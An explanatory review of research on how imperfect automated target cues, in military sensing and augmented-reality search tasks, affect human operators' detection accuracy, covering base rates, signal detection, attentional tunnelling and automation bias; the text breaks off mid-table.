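# Imperfect Automated Target Cueing and How Well Operators Detect Targets

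## What is an automated target cue, and how is its accuracy measured?

In automated target cueing, software points out likely targets to a person searching a scene, a video feed or a sensor image. The target might be a missile launcher in a radar picture, a gunman at the edge of a wood or a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. The software analyses the image and marks each place that looks enough like a target. An automated cue is the mark, arrow or sound that shows the operator where a target probably is.

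Cueing software marks rocks, trees and harmless vehicles as well as targets, so the operator has to check what is at each marked place. It also misses some real targets, so the operator must also search the unmarked ground. These two tasks compete for the operator's time and visual attention.

Armed forces use the term aided target recognition for systems in which software marks or labels possible targets and a person decides about them. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) treat it as the less ambitious branch of automatic target recognition, a field in which a machine such as a homing missile picks its target without human oversight. The abbreviation ATR causes some confusion because different papers use it for "automatic", "aided" and even "augmented" target recognition.

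### Forms of cue and a short history

The most common cue is a box around the suspected target. An arrow at the edge of a display can point to something outside the field of view, an icon can show what type of object the software has found, and a mark on a digital map can show its position to people who never see the original image. A tone or vibration can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, though a plain tone gives no location. Some systems crop the suspected targets out of the scene and show them side by side as small pictures.

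Most of the early work was military. Ratches and colleagues report that the US Army had tested more than 75 recognition systems since the early 1980s. The first ones found no more than 70% of targets even in uncluttered scenes, and identified the type of vehicle little better than chance. Later designs, which compared each suspicious patch with stored templates of known vehicles, found about 80% in low to medium clutter. When the Army gave the same imagery to people and to machines, the people detected 68% of targets on average and the machines 69%. But the machines raised 8.2 false alarms per square degree, about 35 times the people's rate of 0.23. (A square degree is about a square metre seen from 60 metres away.) These results are for 1990s software and don't show how current systems perform, but they explain why engineers of that period kept a human operator involved.

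Helicopters were an early application of automated target cueing. A scout helicopter has to rise above cover to look for enemy vehicles, which exposes it to fire. De Maio and Becker (1994), in *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, tested two aids with 12 Apache aviators in a simulator. One used an infrared camera alone, and the other combined the camera with radar. Both scanned the area automatically and showed the aviator up to 18 detections as small pictures, six at a time, which he accepted or rejected by touching the screen. He could also step through the full camera frames, where the corners of a box marked each detection.

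The Air Force wanted cues because there was no evidence that the coalition had destroyed a single mobile Iraqi Scud launcher in the 1991 Gulf War, and such launchers could drive off within minutes of firing. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), therefore tested cue boxes on radar images from an F-15E fighter. The boxes were white on a green picture, and the observer could switch them on and off with a button.

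More recently, Army Research Laboratory scientists writing in a Defense Systems Information Analysis Center journal (DSIAC, 2020) discussed cues shown to individual soldiers inside rifle scopes and heads-up displays. They preferred a soft glow on the target to a hard-edged box, with the glow brightening as the software's confidence rises. They based these recommendations on general research on attention and had not yet tested them on soldiers with real weapons. Head-worn displays are still developing. Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reports that one manufacturer's chief executive hopes a soldier will direct an AI agent that in turn directs robots and drones.

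A current army programme puts aided target recognition on the small drones that infantry squads carry. At present, soldiers look for targets by watching the drone's video. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a system in which the drone flies to an area, searches it and sends back the targets it detects, which appear on the map application that soldiers already carry. An army research centre and the defence research agency DARPA have been developing the system since 2019, but the army had not fielded it as of August 2025. Lafontaine quotes a squad leader who liked it in trials but does not give the detection and false alarm rates needed to judge it.

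### The four outcomes

A location either contains a target or doesn't, and the aid either marks it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A hit is a target that the aid marks, and a miss is a target that it leaves unmarked. A false alarm is a non-target that it marks, and a correct rejection is a non-target that it leaves unmarked. Every measure of accuracy in this field is calculated from counts of these four outcomes. Schuler (2024) gives the standard measures in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation on how people use faulty alarms, but he uses "overall success likelihood" for what most papers call reliability.

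| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | share of targets that the aid marks |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | share of non-targets that the aid marks |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | share of alerts that are true |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | share of silences that are true |
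| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | share of all cases that the aid gets right |

The hit rate measures how often the aid marks a target when one is present, and the false alarm rate measures how often it makes a mark when none is. An engineer can calculate both on a test range, where the vehicles' locations are known. An operator sees only whether the aid has made a mark and has to judge how likely a target is. PPV is the probability that a target is present when there is a mark, and NPV is the probability that no target is present when there isn't one.

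In the older literature, there is often nothing to divide the false alarms by, because a landscape has no natural number of "non-targets". Engineers instead count false alarms per image, per scan or per square degree, and these counts do not convert easily into one another. De Maio and Becker's worst simulated aid raised 19.8 false alarms per scan. Each scan covered 270 square degrees, so the rate was about 0.07 per square degree, roughly a hundredth of what the Army measured on real recognition systems a few years later. The imagery differed, so the comparison is rough, but the aviators in the simulation clearly had an aid that raised far fewer false alarms than the technology of the day could have achieved.

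### How the base rate changes what an alert is worth

Suppose an operator has 1,000 locations to search, 10 of which hold targets. The base rate, the share of cases in which a target is present, is 1%. The aid marks 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, so it produces 9 hits and 1 miss on the 10 targets, and 99 false alarms and 891 correct rejections on the other 990 locations.

The cue's reliability is (9 + 891) ÷ 1,000, or 90%. Only 9 of its 108 alerts are true, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 8.3%, and an operator who checks the marked locations will find nothing at 11 out of every 12. Of the 892 unmarked locations, 891 are empty, so its negative predictive value (NPV) is 99.9%.

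If half of the locations contain targets, the same aid marks 450 of the 500 targets and 50 of the 500 non-targets, so 90% of its alerts are true.

| Targets in 1,000 locations | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Reliability | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 90% | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

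The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, then

PPV = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

NPV = (1 − b)(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − H)]

When targets are rare, (1 − b)F can be much larger than bH, because marking even a small fraction of the many empty places produces many false alerts. PPV can therefore be low even when the software is good at telling a tank from a bush. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 places contain 10 targets and 990 non-targets. If the aid marks 9 of the targets, it can mark only 9 of the non-targets for half of its alerts to be true.

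This affects how far laboratory results apply in the field. Schuler notes that real hazards are usually rare and that experimenters make them more frequent because a participant who sees one target an hour yields very little data. His own worked example has 40 targets in 100 cases. In a 1996 experiment that See and colleagues review, Entin, Entin and Serfaty showed people scenes of seven to ten objects, about half of them targets. The more accurate of their two settings marked 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets, the same rates as the aid above, so about nine in ten of its marks were correct. The less accurate setting marked 40% of non-targets, and about 69% of its marks were correct. People did better with either setting than with no aid, but at a 1% base rate the PPV of the less accurate setting would have been only about 2%.

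Reliability is a poor guide for the same reason. At a base rate of 1%, an aid that never marks anything is right 99% of the time, which makes it more reliable than the aid in the example even though it finds no targets. A reliability figure means little without the base rate and the mix of false alarms and misses. An aid is called false-alarm-prone if most of its errors are false alarms, and miss-prone if most are misses. The example aid is false-alarm-prone at a base rate of 1%, where it makes 99 false alarms for every miss, but at 50% it makes equal numbers of both.

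### Sensitivity and the alerting threshold

A detector may be bad at telling targets from other things, or it may be good at that but require too little or too much evidence before raising an alert. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for both human observers and machines, measures each problem with a separate number.

The software can be thought of as giving every location a score for how much it resembles a target. The scores of non-targets form a bell curve, and the scores of targets form a second one centred on a higher score. The curves overlap because some non-targets, such as rocks that look like tanks, score higher than some half-hidden tanks. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve. At a d' of zero, the curves coincide and the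 software's marks are no better than chance. Schuler puts near-perfect performance at a d' of about 5.

The aid marks everything that scores above its alerting threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the targets but also marks more of the rocks, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't change d', which measures how far apart the scores of targets and rocks are. Only better sensors or better software can increase that separation.

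One can work out d' from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z of 50% is 0, z of 90% is 1.28 and z of 10% is −1.28. The aid in the example therefore has a d' of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.56. The formula assumes that both distributions are bell-shaped and equally wide, which simplifies the calculation but isn't always true of real detectors.

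With d' fixed at 2.56 and ten targets in 1,000 locations, the designer can still choose among very different aids:

| Threshold | Expected hits (of 10) | Expected false alarms (of 990) | Reliability | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5.9 | 10 | 98.6% | about 38% |
| Middle (the example) | 9 | 99 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Low | 9.9 | 402 | 60% | 2.4% |

The high threshold gives the most reliable aid and the most believable alerts, but it misses four in ten targets. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed target is and how long it takes to dismiss a false mark, and the table includes neither.

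De Maio and Becker built their helicopter study around this distinction. They set each aid to detect either 60% or 90% of the targets on a scan. The more sensitive aid, which combined camera and radar, produced 0.6 false alarms per scan at 60% detection and 4.5 at 90%. The less sensitive aid, which used the camera alone, produced 3.6 and 19.8. Raising detection from 60% to 90% therefore added about four false alarms per scan with the more sensitive aid and about sixteen with the less sensitive one. The method was artificial, because the simulated aids detected a cow or a dead tree about as readily as a tank, and the experimenters produced the false alarm rates by placing between 1 and 22 such objects in the landscape. At the lower threshold used for 90% detection, the aviators took longer to complete their list of targets because they had to reject every false detection by hand.

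A threshold that suits one scene may not suit the next. The software that generated See and colleagues' cue boxes used one setting for a whole series of flights, and it picked out from 0 to 51 suspicious regions per image. The experimenters showed only the four highest-scoring regions, because earlier studies had suggested that operators would tolerate no more than about four false alarms per image.

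### Compliance and reliance

How well the system works depends on both the aid's accuracy and how the operator responds to it. Researchers distinguish between compliance and reliance, a distinction that Schuler credits to papers by Joachim Meyer from 2001 and 2004. Compliance means acting as though a target is present when the aid alerts, and reliance means acting as though no target is present when the aid is silent. An operator can show plenty of one and little of the other.

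An operator complies with the aid by treating a marked object as a target, and relies on it by passing over unmarked ground. PPV determines how often compliance is correct, and NPV how often reliance is correct. With ten targets in 1,000 locations, an operator who complied with every alert would report 9 real targets and 99 harmless objects. An operator who relied on the aid at every unmarked location would skip 892 locations and miss one target. It would therefore be sensible to check this aid's alerts carefully and skip the locations it leaves unmarked, provided that missing one target in ten is tolerable. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

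Compliance and reliance are harder to measure than to define. An operator who correctly reports a target at a marked location may have trusted the mark or checked the image himself, and the response is the same either way. Many cueing systems show the image and the mark on the same screen, so checking takes little effort and isn't recorded. Schuler therefore counts cross-checking, in which the operator consults further information before answering, separately from blind compliance and blind reliance. Without such a measure, a study can show how often operators agreed with the aid, but not why.

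### Comparing aided operators with unaided ones

The standard experiment compares operators who have an aid with an unaided baseline, which is how well similar operators do the same task with no aid. Without this baseline, a high score doesn't show that the aid helped, because the task may have been easy.

See and colleagues had twelve observers look for a Scud launcher in 180 radar images with four cue boxes and in the same 180 images without any, so each observer served as their own baseline. Half of the observers saw the cued images first and half saw them second, so that practice could not favour either condition. In both conditions, the observers located the launcher 79% of the time and took about five and a half seconds. The only overall difference was in confidence, which rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

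An average like this can hide effects that cancel out. Observers scored 71% on the third of the images where all four boxes were false alarms, and 88% on those where the boxes covered the launcher and both of the vehicles parked near it. See and colleagues concluded that wholly false cues are worse than none. The direction of that effect is plausible, but they compared each group of images with the unaided average over all the images, and images in which software cannot find the launcher may well be harder for people too. It would have been better to compare each group with the unaided score on the same images.

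Whether an aid appears to help can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of baseline. In De Maio and Becker's simulator, the helicopter stayed exposed for 258 seconds when the aviator searched by hand but only 37 to 61 seconds with an aid, because the aid did the scanning and the aviator could study the results after dropping back behind cover. The total time to produce the target list fell by more than 50 seconds with the camera-and-radar aid but did not fall with the camera-only aid. Neither aid improved accuracy, but the infrared picture was so clear that aviators found over 98% of targets overall, which left almost no room for improvement.

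Both of these were single-task experiments, in which participants only had to find targets. Real operators also fly, drive, talk on the radio and watch other displays, and much of the reason for giving them an aid is to free them for this other work. Dual-task experiments test this by adding a second task. Schuler lists word searches, compass setting and tracking as second tasks. Tracking is the most common in the studies he describes, and requires the participant to keep a drifting marker in place with a joystick or similar control. In his own experiment, with 25 people in each of five conditions, participants switched between a tracking display and a set of images that might contain a threat. He scored both tasks and recorded the share of time each person spent on the tracking display. An aid that leaves detection unchanged may still be useful if performance on the second task improves.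 An aid may also do harm that appears only in the second task, when false alarms keep drawing the operator away from it.

An aid's published reliability depends on which events the experimenters counted. In a 2006 simulated flight task that Schuler describes, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly missions while an aid monitored for system failures. Each aid caught ten failures and made either five false alarms or five misses. Dixon and Wickens reported the reliability of both aids as 67%, or ten correct out of fifteen events. This calculation seems to leave out the long periods when nothing failed and the aid correctly stayed silent. Including them would give the same aid a much higher reliability, so the 67% figure would not be comparable with one from a study that counts every quiet case as a correct rejection.

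## What happens to targets the aid does not cue?

An aid can leave a target unmarked because it failed to detect a kind of target it was trained to find, or because it was never trained to find that kind. A tank detector's reliability score falls when it misses a tank, but not when it leaves a nearby roadside bomb unmarked, because it wasn't designed to detect bombs. The operator still has to find both while the aid draws attention to something else.

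Attentional tunnelling happens when a cued place or object holds a person's attention and other important things go unnoticed. People miss many rare or camouflaged things even without an aid, so evidence of tunnelling has to come from comparing how often they find the same uncued target when the aid is cueing something nearby and when it isn't.

### The nuclear device experiment

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull made this comparison for the US Army in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998), and published the work as a journal article the following year. They tested eight Army personnel and eight graduate students or staff at the University of Illinois. Each played a scout, sitting in the middle of a ten-foot-wide room with hilly terrain projected on three walls. Head-tracking glasses added green symbols to the view, as a helmet-mounted display would.

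The participants never knew which of four kinds of target to expect.

| Target | Share of trials | Did the aid cue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 30% | Always |
| Soldier | 30% | Never |
| Land mine | 30% | Half the time |
| Nuclear device | 10% | Never |

Several features of the experiment should have helped participants find the nuclear device. The experimenters always placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, where a participant's view would probably sweep across it on the way to that other target. They also gave it a higher contrast with the background than the other targets had, and told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else. Yeh and colleagues call the device "unexpected", but participants knew it existed and encountered it at least 20 times each, so the word here means infrequent rather than unforeseen.

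The cue was an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a reticle, a frame like the one in a gun sight, once the target came into view. While searching, participants also watched a bar that grew across the lower left of the display and had to press a button within five seconds of it passing a marker. This task represented jamming an enemy who was tracking their radio. The cues never pointed at an empty place or the wrong object, so any harm in this experiment came from correct cues.

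Participants found about 98% of the tanks and soldiers. Mines give the fairest measure of the cue's effect because they appeared both with and without a cue. Participants found more than 90% of both cued and uncued mines, but they found the cued ones much faster.

Participants found the nuclear device on 72% of trials when it was near an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it was near a cued tank. A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand such experiments. Soldier and civilian participants showed the same pattern, so military training did not protect against it.

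However, every tank had a cue and no soldier did, so the 19-point gap combines the effect of the cue with any effect of the tank itself. A tank may hold attention more than a soldier does even without an arrow pointing to it. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem with the mines by cueing half of them, but they never put a nuclear device beside a mine. Cueing half the tanks and half the soldiers would have separated the two effects.

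### Whether the symbols move with the scene

Yeh and colleagues also tested two ways of drawing the symbols, with eight people using each. In the world-referenced version, the arrow pointed at the target's position, the reticle settled on the target, and the compass scale stayed aligned with the real horizon as the participant's head moved. In the screen-referenced version, the arrow and the reticle stayed in one place near the bottom of the display, so the reticle showed only that the target was somewhere in view.

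People found the nuclear device 17% more often with the world-referenced display. The statistical support is thin, because the difference was just significant for devices near soldiers and not significant for devices near tanks, where it would have mattered most. Yeh and colleagues suggested that symbols that move with the landscape make it easier to attend to the display and the landscape together. They did not attribute the improvement to the reticle's more exact position, because the improvement appeared even on trials with no cue. Wickens had earlier reported a similar benefit for aircraft head-up displays, which usually make unexpected events harder to notice. Aligning the symbols with the runway removed that problem.

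With the world-referenced display, participants distinguished friendly tanks and soldiers from hostile ones less accurately and took longer to report compass bearings. They took longer because the compass scale left the display when they looked down, and they had to look up again to read it. Yeh and colleagues had no good explanation for the errors in telling friend from foe.

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

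In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft while searching for camouflaged targets. The aid cued some of the targets, and its cues were 100% reliable in one condition and 75% reliable in the other. Cues again helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable.

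Two earlier publications report the same result. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, also tested 16 military personnel with cues that were 100% and 75% reliable. Half steered through the terrain, and half watched a route that someone else had steered. Participants detected more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. Yeh's doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports this in almost the same words. The matching designs suggest that all three publications draw on the same participants, so counting them as three separate confirmations would be unwise.

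A less reliable cue can make people better at noticing other things because it leads them to search more of the scene. A participant who has followed an always-correct cue to a target gains nothing by searching further for that target. If the cue is right only three times in four, the participant will sometimes find no target at the marked place and have to keep searching, including near the mark. After this happens a few times, a sensible person starts to look around before answering, even on trials where the cue is correct.

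Cues that point only roughly at a target seem to have a similar effect. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments comparing cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a hand-held one. Cues more than 7.5 degrees off still helped, though slightly less. The imprecision lowered people's trust in the cues, and people who trusted them less attended to a wider area on trials after the automation had unexpectedly failed.

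This last result supports an explanation based on trust, but time may matter as well. An unreliable cue makes the search longer, which keeps uncued objects in view for longer. That alone could raise their detection rate, regardless of how much the participant trusts the aid. The result is not a reason to build less reliable aids, because the 75% cues gave less help with the expected targets, and people sometimes accepted the wrong objects that the cues marked.

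### Three explanations for the missed targets

"Tunnelling" describes a result that at least three processes could produce. The cue might change the order of search, so that people look at the marked place first. It might end the search early, because people stop looking once they have found one target. Or it might weaken processing of whatever lies near the mark, so that people look straight at an uncued target and fail to recognise it.

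These explanations make different predictions about where people look, and about what would happen if they had plenty of time and had to search the whole scene.

| What the cue does | Do the eyes reach the uncued target? | Result of a full search with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the order of search | Yes, but later | People find the target late |
| Ends the search early | Often not | Most of the extra misses disappear |
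| Weakens processing near the mark | Yes | The extra misses remain |

In their 1998 experiment, Yeh and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes did not report a target that had passed through their field of view. The researchers could not tell whether the participant had looked at the target, because the equipment tracked participants' heads and not their eyes.

Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025), in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, recorded eye movements in two experiments on a much simpler task. Their 20 participants looked for a letter T among Ls on a mottled grey background. Each display held 24 letters, and half of the displays contained a T. The cue was a yellow box around every letter, which showed where the letters were but not which one was the T. In one of the experiments, participants saw each of 384 displays twice,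 once with boxes and once without, so the two conditions could be compared on the same images.

The researchers borrowed a distinction from radiology between search errors, in which the eyes never land on the target, and recognition errors, in which they land on it and move away without the person registering it. If boxes direct gaze better, they should reduce search errors, and if they help people process what is inside them, they should reduce recognition errors.

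The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest targets, which differed from the background by 15 steps on a grey scale of 0 to 255. The improvement came from fewer search errors. *Errors in Visual Search*, a fuller account of the same work by Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, reports that people's gaze landed closer to the letters and stayed for less time at each stop when boxes were on the display. They seemed to have looked briefly at most of the faint targets they still missed. Li and colleagues had to adapt the radiologists' method to reach this conclusion, because a glance two degrees away from a letter may be enough to identify a bold T but not a faint one.

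In this task, a cue changed where people looked but did little to improve their recognition of what was there. If the same is true of military cues, operators miss uncued targets mainly because they don't look at them. That fits a change in search order or an early end to the search better than it fits weakened processing. The inference is indirect, however. Every letter had a box, so the experiments could not have shown whether a box makes an unmarked neighbour harder to recognise. The boxes also gave people no reason to stop searching, since a box was no indication that the letter inside was the T.

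The rules of the 1998 experiment provide some evidence that the search ended early. Participants could report only one object per trial, and the display went dark once they did. Those who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it therefore lost any chance of finding the nuclear device. Uncued soldiers took longer to find, which gave participants more time to come across the device.

The response times fit this account. When people reported the device beside a cued tank, they were slightly faster than they usually were to report cued tanks. They also found the device faster beside a cued tank than beside an uncued soldier. This pattern would arise if the arrow brought people quickly to the right area and they reported the device only when they noticed it before the tank. On this reading, the cue changed the order of search, but looking at the tank first would have done little harm if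 the trial had continued afterwards.

There is some evidence that symbols can also make nearby things harder to see, although this may have more to do with clutter than with attention. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared helmet-mounted and hand-held displays again. With few symbols, the helmet display was better for cued targets, because people didn't have to look down, but it gave no benefit for uncued ones. When the experimenters filled it with information irrelevant to the task, people detected targets less well than with the hand-held display, and the loss grew with the amount of data they had to inspect. A crowded overlay can obscure objects behind it. Moving or removing symbols, or making the cue less conspicuous, should reduce this problem but would not stop a person from ending the search too soon.

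### A smaller effect in recent experiments

The most extensive recent attempt to measure tunnelling found much less of it. Warden's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (2024), which Wickens co-supervised, reports three experiments with psychology students. In each, participants studied a picture of an ordinary object, such as a rock or a piece of metal, then searched for it among similar objects in a natural landscape. On about one trial in six, the scene also contained an explosive device. The aid never cued the device, and participants knew that finding it took priority.

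The experiments used increasingly realistic equipment. In the first, 47 people searched photographs on a very wide monitor. In the second, 33 people wore an augmented-reality headset whose display covered only 43 degrees of a much wider scene. In the third, 40 people moved along a 137-foot path in virtual reality. Warden tested many kinds of cue, including arrows, outlines, small maps and a line from the centre of the view to the target. The cues were always right in half of the trials and right 83% of the time in the other half. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025), a later conference paper, describes a similar experiment with targets inside and outside the immediate field of view.

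The cues helped a great deal with the ordinary objects. On the monitor, they cut the average search time from 5.0 seconds to 3.2 and the error rate from 13.5% to 4.5%. The benefits were also large in the other two experiments.

Cueing the ordinary object had a small and uncertain effect on how often participants missed the explosive device. On the monitor, they missed it on 47.7% of trials when the aid cued the ordinary object and on 43.5% when there was no cue, but this difference could easily be chance. With the headset, they missed it about 65% of the time, again with no significant effect of cueing. In virtual reality, cueing increased misses by an estimated 7 percentage points or so, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from a decrease of 3 points to an increase of 17. When Warden pooled all three experiments, the estimated increase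 was roughly 4 or 5 points, with an interval from a decrease of 1 to an increase of 10.

All three results lean towards tunnelling, but Warden argues that the experiments had too few relevant trials to confirm it. In the first two experiments, each participant met the device about 30 times with a cue on the ordinary object, but only twice with no cue. From two trials, a person's miss rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the baseline is very noisy. By contrast, every participant in the nuclear device experiment saw at least 20 devices, divided between two situations. If the true effect is as small as Warden's pooled estimate, a study of the same design would need roughly 400 participants, rather than the 119 she had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

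A small sample can explain why a small effect was not statistically significant, but not why the effect was so small. The upper end of Warden's pooled interval is 10 points, below the 19-point gap in the 1998 experiment. Unless one of the two results is due to chance, the tasks must have differed in some way that changed the effect.

The most obvious explanation for the smaller effect is the rule for ending a trial. Warden's participants could select both objects and were told to find the ordinary one even when a nuclear device was present. They also chose when to move on to the next trial, so they could keep looking for the device after finding the cued object. If the earlier participants missed the device largely because the trial ended too soon, this change should have removed much of the effect, and it roughly did. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the comparison is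 only suggestive.

The visibility of the rare target also differed. The nuclear device had a higher contrast than its surroundings, and people who were not following an arrow found it 72% of the time. For the monitor and headset experiments, Warden reduced the contrast and brightness of every object so that none would stand out. Her participants missed nearly half of the explosive devices on the monitor even without a cue. When people already miss a target that often, a cue has less room to reduce detection further.

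Rarity probably contributed to those misses, since people put less effort into looking for something they seldom find. But it can't account for the difference between the experiments. Warden's device appeared on 17% of trials and the nuclear device on 10%, so rarity alone should have made the tunnelling effect only slightly larger in 1998. Like most laboratory targets, both devices were also far more common than real threats, so neither experiment shows how a cue affects the search for something that turns up once a month.

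Warden's participants may also have had more reason to look around. Half of their cued trials came from blocks in which the aid was sometimes wrong, and unreliable cues had reduced tunnelling in the earlier work. Even in the blocks with perfect cues, they were told to check that the marked object matched the picture they had studied. A more compelling cue may still carry a greater risk. On the monitor, participants searched for the ordinary object most accurately when a line led straight to it, but they missed about 11 percentage points more of the explosive devices with this line than with no cue. That difference fell just short of significance, and she tested many others.

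In both sets of experiments, the uncued target was usually fairly close to the cued one. A cue that draws the eyes to the right part of the scene may help people find a second target there. That would explain why Warden's participants, when they found the device on the monitor, found it sooner if the ordinary object was cued. An operator who follows a cue to one end of a valley gets no such help with a target at the other end. The same worry applies to a radiologist whose software marks a harmless spot in one part of a mammogram but not a cancer elsewhere.

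To separate the three explanations, an experiment would need to track people's eyes, cue the same kinds of object on some trials but not others, place the uncued target sometimes near the mark and sometimes far from it, and vary whether the scene stays visible after the first report. If most of the extra misses vanished when people could keep searching, the remedy would be mostly procedural. Operators should then be able to report a marked target without losing the image, and should finish searching the scene before they move on.

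## What happens when the cue is wrong?

In the nuclear device experiment, every cue was correct, and the harm came from what people overlooked while following the cues. An incorrect cue can also lead the operator to the wrong answer. The aid may mark something that isn't a target, such as a rock, or place the mark a few degrees to one side of a real target. It may also mark a real person or vehicle but suggest the wrong identity, for example by labeling a friendly soldier as hostile. An operator can catch a marked rock by looking closely at it, and a misplaced mark by looking around it. To catch a wrong identity, the operator must see enough detail to tell one kind of person or vehicle from another.

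Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output without checking it enough against the available evidence. In target search, the usual sign is accepting false marks that people could have recognised as false. A wrong answer after a wrong cue doesn't prove bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the aid. For a fair test, researchers need to measure how often people choose the wrong object in the same scene when nothing points to it, and most experiments provide only part of that comparison.

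### Marks on the wrong object

In a 2023 study, Warden and colleagues tested 56 psychology students with an augmented-reality headset. Each student sat facing 48 objects spread over a half-circle at floor, table and shelf height. Each object was made of five coloured toy bricks, and many looked alike. The student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it. On some trials, an arrow pointed to the object's position in the room. On others, the headset showed either a small overhead map with a box around the object or an icon, which was the picture itself and stayed in view throughout the search. Some trials had no cue.

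The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on two in every twelve trials (17%) for the other half. On the trials with wrong cues, the student studied a picture of an object that wasn't in the room, and the arrow or map indicated an object there that differed from the pictured one in two features, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present". The researchers warned the second group that the cues might be wrong, but nobody in either group received feedback during the test.

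The arrow was the fastest cue and saved about ten seconds per search. The map took two or three seconds longer than the arrow, and the icon took about 15 seconds longer. This made the icon slower than searching with no cue, although it improved accuracy. Students found the right object 65% of the time without a cue. A correct cue raised this to 89% with the arrow and 80% with the icon, while a wrong cue lowered it to 13% with the arrow and 43% with the icon. The map produced almost the same pattern as the arrow.

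The arrow was both the most helpful cue and the one people followed most blindly, because it left them only one object to check. They had to check that object against their memory of the picture. The icon gave no location, so its users had to inspect objects one at a time, about half of the 48 on average, but they could compare each one directly with the picture. That comparison is slow, but it exposes lookalikes. The arrow still helped on average. With two wrong cues in every twelve, students' scores with the arrow work out to about 76% overall, compared with 65% without a cue.

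Warden and colleagues attributed most of the errors with wrong arrows to automation bias, which probably overstates its effect. On the trials they counted as wrong for the icon, the headset still displayed the correct picture, and nothing directed the student to the lookalike. Yet icon users picked an object 57% of the time when they should have answered "not present", so many students would evidently have made this mistake without an arrow. The researchers allowed for ordinary human error by using the unaided error rate of roughly 30%, but that rate came from all the uncued trials, and the target was in the room on most of them. The 30-point gap between the arrow and the icon is a more cautious estimate of the harm, though part of that gap arose because arrow users had no picture in front of them.

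Students made the opposite mistake when the arrow was always correct. They scored 92%, although they would have scored 100% by selecting whatever it pointed to. Some of them must have looked at the right object and rejected it. Checking a cue against a weak memory can therefore lead someone to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

When experimenters script an aid's errors, they may choose mistakes that real software wouldn't make. *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (Raikwar, 2024) reports an experiment, run with Wickens, Warden and four others, that used a working detector instead. The team trained a small neural network on 40,000 computer-generated images of toy-brick objects and fixed a camera to the front of the headset. An arrow pointed to the object the network identified as the target, and it could move to a different object as the wearer turned and the camera got a better view.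 For 25 participants, the arrow relied on this detector, which was right 88.9% of the time. For another 28, it used the objects' known positions and was always right. Everyone also searched for the same 40 objects without a cue.

The perfect arrow raised accuracy from 88% to 99% and cut the average search from 9.2 seconds to 3.7. The detector's arrow cut it only from 9.7 seconds to 8.3 and made no significant difference to accuracy, which was about 90% with or without it. When the detector picked the wrong object, participants followed it 88 of 112 times. They took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 7.3 when the arrow was right, so a wrong arrow made them much slower than having no arrow. Raikwar suggests that they often suspected the error, looked for a better match, failed to find one and went back to the marked object. A warning to be careful would do less to prevent this than to prevent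 people from accepting the cue at first sight.

Raikwar reports accuracy of 88.3% with correct cues and 33.1% with wrong ones, but 90.7% overall for the same group, which is impossible because an average can't be higher than both of its parts. The 88.3% may be a misprint, since a score of about 98% would fit the overall figure. The dissertation also concludes that a real detector causes more automation bias than scripted errors do, but participants did better on wrong-cue trials with the real detector than in the 2023 experiment, which suggests the opposite. That difference may have little to do with whether the errors were real or scripted. When the real detector failed, the target was still in the room, so a participant who distrusted the arrow could find it, whereas Warden's students had to conclude that the target was absent.

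In the Air Force's radar images, observers looking for the Scud launcher did worse with four false cue boxes than with none. See and colleagues broke this result down by background. The vehicles stood in open ground at one site, on a road beside a line of trees at another, and among scattered pines and bushes at the third, which produced the most confusing radar image.

| Background | Correct, no boxes | Correct, four false boxes | Seconds, no boxes | Seconds, four false boxes |
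|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 100% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Line of trees | 80% | 61% | 4.8 | 6.2 |
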